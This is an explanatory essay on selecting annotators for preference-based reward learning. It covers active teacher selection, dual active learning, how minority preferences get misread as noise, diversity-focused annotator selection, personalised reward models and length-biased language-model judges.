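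Choosing which professor to ask also worked much better than picking one at random, which typically left the system unable to identify the best conference. But two of the three professors were guessing or nearly guessing, so random choice wasted about two thirds of the questions. The benefit would be smaller with more typical annotators.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the middle professor's answers may sometimes be more informative than the best professor's, for the reason Barnett and colleagues gave. With these numbers, the effect is too weak to use. The middle professor would prefer an application paper to a benchmark paper 50.75% of the time if the gap were 3 and 50.25% of the time if it were 1, and telling those rates apart would take about 40,000 answers.

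### Testing vaccines

In a second experiment, the annotators were medical tests for COVID-19. The items were patients with no symptoms (utility 8), a cough (3) or a fever (0.5). The arms were Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, with average utilities of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. The system could use a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 or a laboratory (RT-PCR) test costing $62. Freedman and colleagues estimated each one's β from published studies of its accuracy.

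Active teacher selection identified Vaccine A with few tests. The baselines with fixed exploration periods also identified it but ran too many tests. A baseline that chose among the three arms at random and never ran a test learned nothing about which vaccine worked, but it earned slightly more reward than active teacher selection.

Discounting helps explain this. Choosing arms at random earns an average of 6.1 per step, 81% of what Vaccine A earns. With the discount used in the conference test, each step counts 1% less than the one before. Spending the first 21 steps on tests would therefore cancel the whole benefit of giving everyone Vaccine A afterwards rather than choosing at random throughout, even if the tests were free.

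The reward also left out the main purpose of a vaccine trial, which is to help the people vaccinated after it ends. The same could happen with preference labels, whose value comes mostly from the model trained on them later. A developer who wants the system to learn has to value the reward model's final accuracy separately.

### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) select the comparison and the annotator in one step. They give each annotator a separate β for each category of question, so a lawyer can have a high β for law and a low one for music. Their reward model takes numerical features of an answer from a frozen language model and learns one weight for each feature.

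To decide what to ask, the method keeps an information matrix, a table with a row and a column for every weight. The matrix records how precisely the labels so far determine each weight and which combinations of weights remain uncertain. Each label adds

β² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the annotator picks the first answer and z is the difference between the two answers' features. The first two factors are the information measure from the section on noisy annotators, and zzᵀ determines which weights the label is about.

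D-optimal design chooses the label that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which grows as the range of plausible weights shrinks. Suppose a reward model has one weight for accuracy and one for politeness, and the labels so far carry 10 units of information about the first, 1 unit about the second and none about combinations of the two. The determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. Another unit of information about accuracy would raise it to 11, while another unit about politeness would raise it to 20. The method would therefore favor a comparison that depends on politeness and an annotator suited to judging it.

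After each answer, the method refits the reward model and rescores all the remaining combinations. Choosing labels in batches of 50 instead of one by one cut the time for one simulated run from about 1,000 seconds to 28.

Liu and colleagues first simulated 20 annotators and five categories of question, collecting 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 comparisons. They then used PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. A Gemma model with 7 billion parameters supplied the features, and the method chose 5,000 labels. To test the reward model, they had it pick the best of two to four answers to each question and looked up the human score for that answer. The table shows the results.

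| What the method chose actively | Error in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the comparisons and the annotators was best everywhere, but on PRISM it beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1.0 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing comparisons produced most of the gain in the simulation, where people followed the assumed choice model exactly, but on PRISM it did worse than random choice when used alone. The gains from choosing both were larger on some outside benchmarks. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, the reward model was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for random choice. On Python code, the figures were 58.0% and 53.4%,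 both close to guessing.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the annotator with the highest β isn't necessarily the most informative, and conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers about legal questions. That is good advice if non-lawyers err mainly on close calls. But people without legal training may make the same serious mistake, such as preferring a badly wrong answer because they don't notice that a cited law is irrelevant. This is a shared bias, which the choice model treats as independent noise.

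Before choosing any labels, Liu and colleagues fitted the reward weights and the β values to existing preference data, which a developer starting a new project would have to buy first. They also fixed every group's β at 1 for one topic, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on it. In a simulation, overestimating the β values did little harm, but underestimates were not tested.

### When annotators want different things

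These methods assume that annotators share one utility function and differ only in how reliably they follow it. If annotators want different things, the same calculations can exclude a minority's preferences.

Suppose seven of ten annotators like blunt feedback on their writing and choose it 90% of the time. The other three like gentle feedback and choose it 90% of the time. Blunt feedback gets 66% of the votes, so a model with a single utility function ranks it higher. The three dissenters then appear to pick the worse option 90% of the time. Their β would be negative, but these models don't allow that, so the best fit is β = 0, the value for someone who chooses at random. A selection rule would exclude them, although they are as consistent as the majority.

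This may affect PRISM, because its users plausibly disagreed about what a good answer is. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by the same three statisticians who developed dual active learning, describes variation among PRISM's users as a signal worth studying rather than a nuisance. Freedman and colleagues, who deliberately limited their method to shared utilities, warn that β estimates could vary with seniority, education or cultural background. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and constraining how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

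Keeping every label can also bias the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't express a preference, because people make up an answer on the spot or read the question differently. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so they would not have averaged out.

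A developer can partly separate noise from disagreement by showing people some comparisons twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers. If three of ten annotators prefer gentle feedback, they would repeat their answers about as often as the other seven, while someone who is guessing would repeat theirs only half the time. This check can't identify a person who is consistently wrong about a fact, so factual questions also need some items with known answers.

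### Asking for a wider range of views

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, choose annotators for the variety of their views instead of their reliability. Their approach draws on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. In this setting, the worst-off are the annotators whose opinions the trained model predicts least well.

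The method first picks an item and then picks one person to label it. One rule picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the person whose earlier items were least like the new one, and a third picks the person whose labelling history is least like that of the other available annotators. The aim is to train a classifier that predicts how opinions divide, not just the majority's answer.

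The table shows results on DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people rated for safety, with an average of 73 ratings per conversation. Divergence measures the distance between predicted and actual opinions, so lower is better. The last column covers the 10% of annotators with the worst results.

| Who rates each chosen conversation | Ratings saved | Overall divergence | Divergence for the worst-off |
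|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for all conversations | – | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| Everyone, for randomly chosen conversations | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.425 |
| A random person | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| The person whose earlier items differ most | 38.2% | 0.098 | 0.447 |
| The person least like the other annotators | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

Choosing the person at random saved nearly as much as the best rule, so almost all of the saving came from collecting one rating at a time. Choosing unusual people helped the worst-off annotators but made the overall predictions less accurate. This rule gave unusual views too much weight, so late in training the ratings collected under it showed about the right amount of disagreement for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random selection.

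Choosing annotators made little difference on tweets and social-media comments with only three or four labels each, because there were few people to choose from. All of these experiments reused labels that people had already given. In a live project, the developer could ask anyone in the pool, which might make the choice matter more.

### Separate reward models for separate groups

Another way to handle differing values is to let the utility function vary between people. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes personalised reward models, whose weights depend on information about the annotator. If each of PRISM's 14 groups had a separate reward model using Gemma's 3,072 features, dividing 5,000 labels equally would give each group about 357 labels to fit 3,072 weights. Personalised models therefore usually assume that people differ along only a few dimensions, so that groups can share most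 of what the model learns.

Giving each annotator a separate utility function also makes β harder to interpret. A person's choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap, so a noisy annotator with strong preferences looks the same as a careful annotator with weak ones. A shared utility function solves this problem by giving everyone the same gaps. Without one, a developer needs other evidence of reliability, such as answers to questions with known answers or ratings of how strong each preference is.

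Even with an accurate reward model for every group, the developer has to decide what the policy should do when the reward models conflict. The policy could maximise the average reward, protect the group with the lowest reward or behave differently for different users. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Freedman proposes representing stakeholders' values explicitly and combining them when filtering a model's outputs. Selecting annotators better doesn't settle how to combine those values, which is a question for social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

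### How far this has reached language-model training

The PRISM experiment is the closest of these studies to ordinary language-model training. It used ratings from real people and features from a 7-billion-parameter model, but it trained only the final layer of a reward model and did not train a policy. Each PRISM comparison comes with one user's profile and preference, so the data don't show how a different group would have judged the same two answers. The experiment therefore can't fully test what happens when a developer sends a question to a different annotator.

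Active teacher selection is much further from that scale. It updates probabilities over a list of every possible state, and its test problems had three items, three arms and three annotators. Using it with a neural reward model would require approximate updates, for example from an ensemble. Freedman and colleagues call this a significant engineering challenge, though they expect simpler rules based on price and reliability to be useful at any scale.

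Recent work on active learning mostly covers how to choose comparisons, not how to choose the people who label them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) leaves multiple annotators to future work. In its experiment with labels from a real crowd, its active methods did no better than random selection. A developer today could probably get most of the benefit of choosing annotators with a simple method. The developer would measure each annotator's reliability by topic on a small common set of comparisons, send specialist questions to those who do well, and guarantee every group a minimum share of the rest.

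### Language-model judges as cheap annotators

The hidden utility bandit doesn't require annotators to be people, as the vaccine test shows. A developer could add a judge to the list with a low price and a β estimated from its verdicts. But a judge that consistently prefers long answers violates the assumption of a shared utility function, just as a human minority does. If several judges share the preference and supply most of the labels, they will get high β values, much as they would look accurate under Dawid-Skene, and there will be little reason to pay for human labels.

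Asking a consistent judge the same question 25 times would not show how large a gap is, because its answers barely vary. If a model reports the probability of its verdict, a single call can indicate the size of the gap, though these probabilities are often overconfident.

A better model would give each judge its own bias as well as its own β. For a bias towards length, the difference that determines a judge's choice would be

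quality gap + bonus × difference in length,

while people's choices would depend on the quality gap alone. The judge's labels could then teach the reward model about accuracy or tone, but not about how much length should count, because they reveal only the sum of length's true value and the judge's bonus. A D-optimal design based on this model would send people comparisons between answers of different lengths and leave many of the others to the judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) takes up this combination of experimental design and biased judges.

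The correction works only for biases the developer included in the model, so humans should still label some randomly chosen comparisons.
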